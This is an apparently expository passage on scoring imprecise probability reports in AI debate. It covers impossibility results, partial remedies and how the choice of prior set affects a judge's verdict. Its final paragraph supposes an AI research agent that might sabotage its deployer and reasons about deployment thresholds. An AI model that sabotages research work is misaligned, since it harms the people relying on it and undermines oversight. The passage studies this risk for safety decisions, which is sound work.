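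Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number can make the honest range the uniquely best report. One score they examine adds together a penalty for the lower end *a* and a penalty for the upper end *b*:

$$(1-a)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad a^2 + b^2 + 1 \ \text{ if it does not}$$

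A debater who honestly reports 31% to 80% receives a penalty of 1.52 if regulators approve the drug and 1.73 if they do not. A debater who reports exactly 50% receives a penalty of 1.50 in both cases, so the debater does better by claiming precision it does not have.

The problem is not peculiar to this formula. Under any scoring rule, a report amounts to a pair of penalties, one for each outcome. A proper rule for single probabilities already offers a continuous curve of such pairs, from 0% to 100%. Now add a range with its own pair:

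1. If the pair is good enough that someone with an exact probability would prefer it to their honest report, the rule rewards false vagueness.
2. If it is not, some single probability has penalties at least as low for both outcomes, so the debater loses nothing by reporting that number instead of the range.

Later work has confirmed and extended the limit. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version to argue that one cannot both judge beliefs by their accuracy and represent them as sets. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, show that if an honest report must do at least as well as any other under every prior in the set, the score has to be the same for all reports, which gives a debater no reason to prefer an honest report to a dishonest one.

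The difficulty of rewarding plain statements extends beyond ranges. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which concerns getting honest answers from AI systems, cites a proof that no scoring rule can elicit a distribution's mode, its most probable value.

### Partial remedies

Some systems avoid the problem by not scoring ranges. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), about a medical expert system, converts experts' ranges into single numbers and scores those with the Brier score. This tests the numbers but gives experts no reason to report ranges of the right width.

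Seidenfeld and colleagues offer a way around their own theorem, which is to score the lower end first and use the upper end's score only to break ties. This works for a forecaster who follows maximin, but training normally needs a single number as the reward. A developer could instead ask for the two ends in separate tasks with separate rewards. That would still require a debater that optimises for its worst case, while ordinary training favours the highest average reward.

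Singh and colleagues get further by involving the person who will use the forecast:

1. The judge announces several ways of combining the ends of a range, and how likely the judge is to use each.
2. The debater reports its range.
3. The judge draws one of the ways at random. For instance, three quarters of the weight on the lower end and one quarter on the upper turns 31% to 80% into 43%.
4. The judge takes the best action for that probability, and the debater receives a share of what it earns.

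If the debater knew the weights in advance, it could do just as well by reporting 43% alone. Drawing them at random makes both ends matter. But the proof assumes that the debater uses the judge's weights to evaluate its own prospects. A model trained to maximise average reward may behave as though it had a single probability, say 63%. It would then do best by reporting 63% for both ends, whichever weights the judge drew.

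Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, also tie the score to a decision made by someone who follows maximin. They find that the range with the best score need not be calibrated, so a developer may have to choose between useful ranges and trustworthy ones. Calibration alone is too weak a test. Höltgen calls ranges calibrated if the number of events falls between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Of the 150 drugs with good mechanisms in the earlier example, regulators approved 66. If each drug is given a range of 10% to 50%, the sums are 15 and 75, so the ranges pass. Ranges of 0% to 100% would also pass, however many drugs were approved.

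The most promising approach for debate is probably to reward the parts of a verdict that can be checked. A break-even prior of 20% is equivalent to a Bayes factor of 4, which a developer can test against past trials. The arithmetic in a table is also easy to check. For a credal set, the developer can ask each forecaster for a single probability, score it with a proper scoring rule, and let the judge build the range from their answers. This gives each forecaster a reason to be honest, though copies of one model may all give the same number and make the range too narrow.

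### Which priors belong in the set

An obvious objection is that the debaters will now argue about the set. Leamer's critics said much the same. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* argues that choosing which assumptions to vary is as arbitrary as the selective reporting Leamer wanted to replace. A regress is also possible, since a judge unsure which set is right might want a set of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia's practical answer is to add complexity only as far as the problem requires.

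That answer works when every set the debaters propose leads to the same verdict. The break-even prior shows when this happens.

| Bayes factor | Break-even prior | Does it matter whether the set includes 10%? | Does it matter whether it includes 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 4.8% | No | Yes |
| 100 | 1.0% | No | No |

With a Bayes factor of 20, the judge reaches the same verdict whether the set starts at 8% or 12%, so Alice and Bob don't have to settle that disagreement. To change the verdict, Alice would have to defend a prior below 4.8%, less than half the rate she started with. The remaining question is whether any such prior is reasonable, and approval records may be enough to answer it.

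Records can also narrow the dispute by ruling out some priors. If Bob's class has 40 approvals among 80 candidates, the judge can drop rates below 39% for that class. But this does not rule out Alice's 10%, which is an accurate rate for a different class. With a Bayes factor of 4, the judge's verdict is "it depends" if her prior is included and "more likely than not" if it is excluded. The argument over which priors to include is therefore the original argument about reference classes.

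The rule helps whichever debater benefits from an undecided verdict. Alice originally had to persuade the judge to start from 10%. Now she only has to show that 10% is a reasonable starting point, while Bob has to show that it is not. If "it depends" leads to the same action as "no", as it would for an investor who funds only drugs likely to succeed, Alice wins in practice without having to show that her prior is the right one.

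This matters more when there are no records to limit the set. Suppose a company will deploy an AI research agent only if the probability of sabotage is below 0.1%, and safety tests have reduced the odds of sabotage by a factor of 10. Alice starts from 0.5% and reaches 0.05%, while Bob starts from 5% and reaches about 0.5%. The break-even prior is about 1%. If the company requires every prior in the set to favour deployment, Bob can block it by getting 5% into the set. If one favourable prior is enough, Alice can secure deployment by getting 0.5% into the set. The company has to choose between these rules based on how much worse it thinks sabotage would be than an unnecessary delay, and it should choose before it knows which debater the rule will help.
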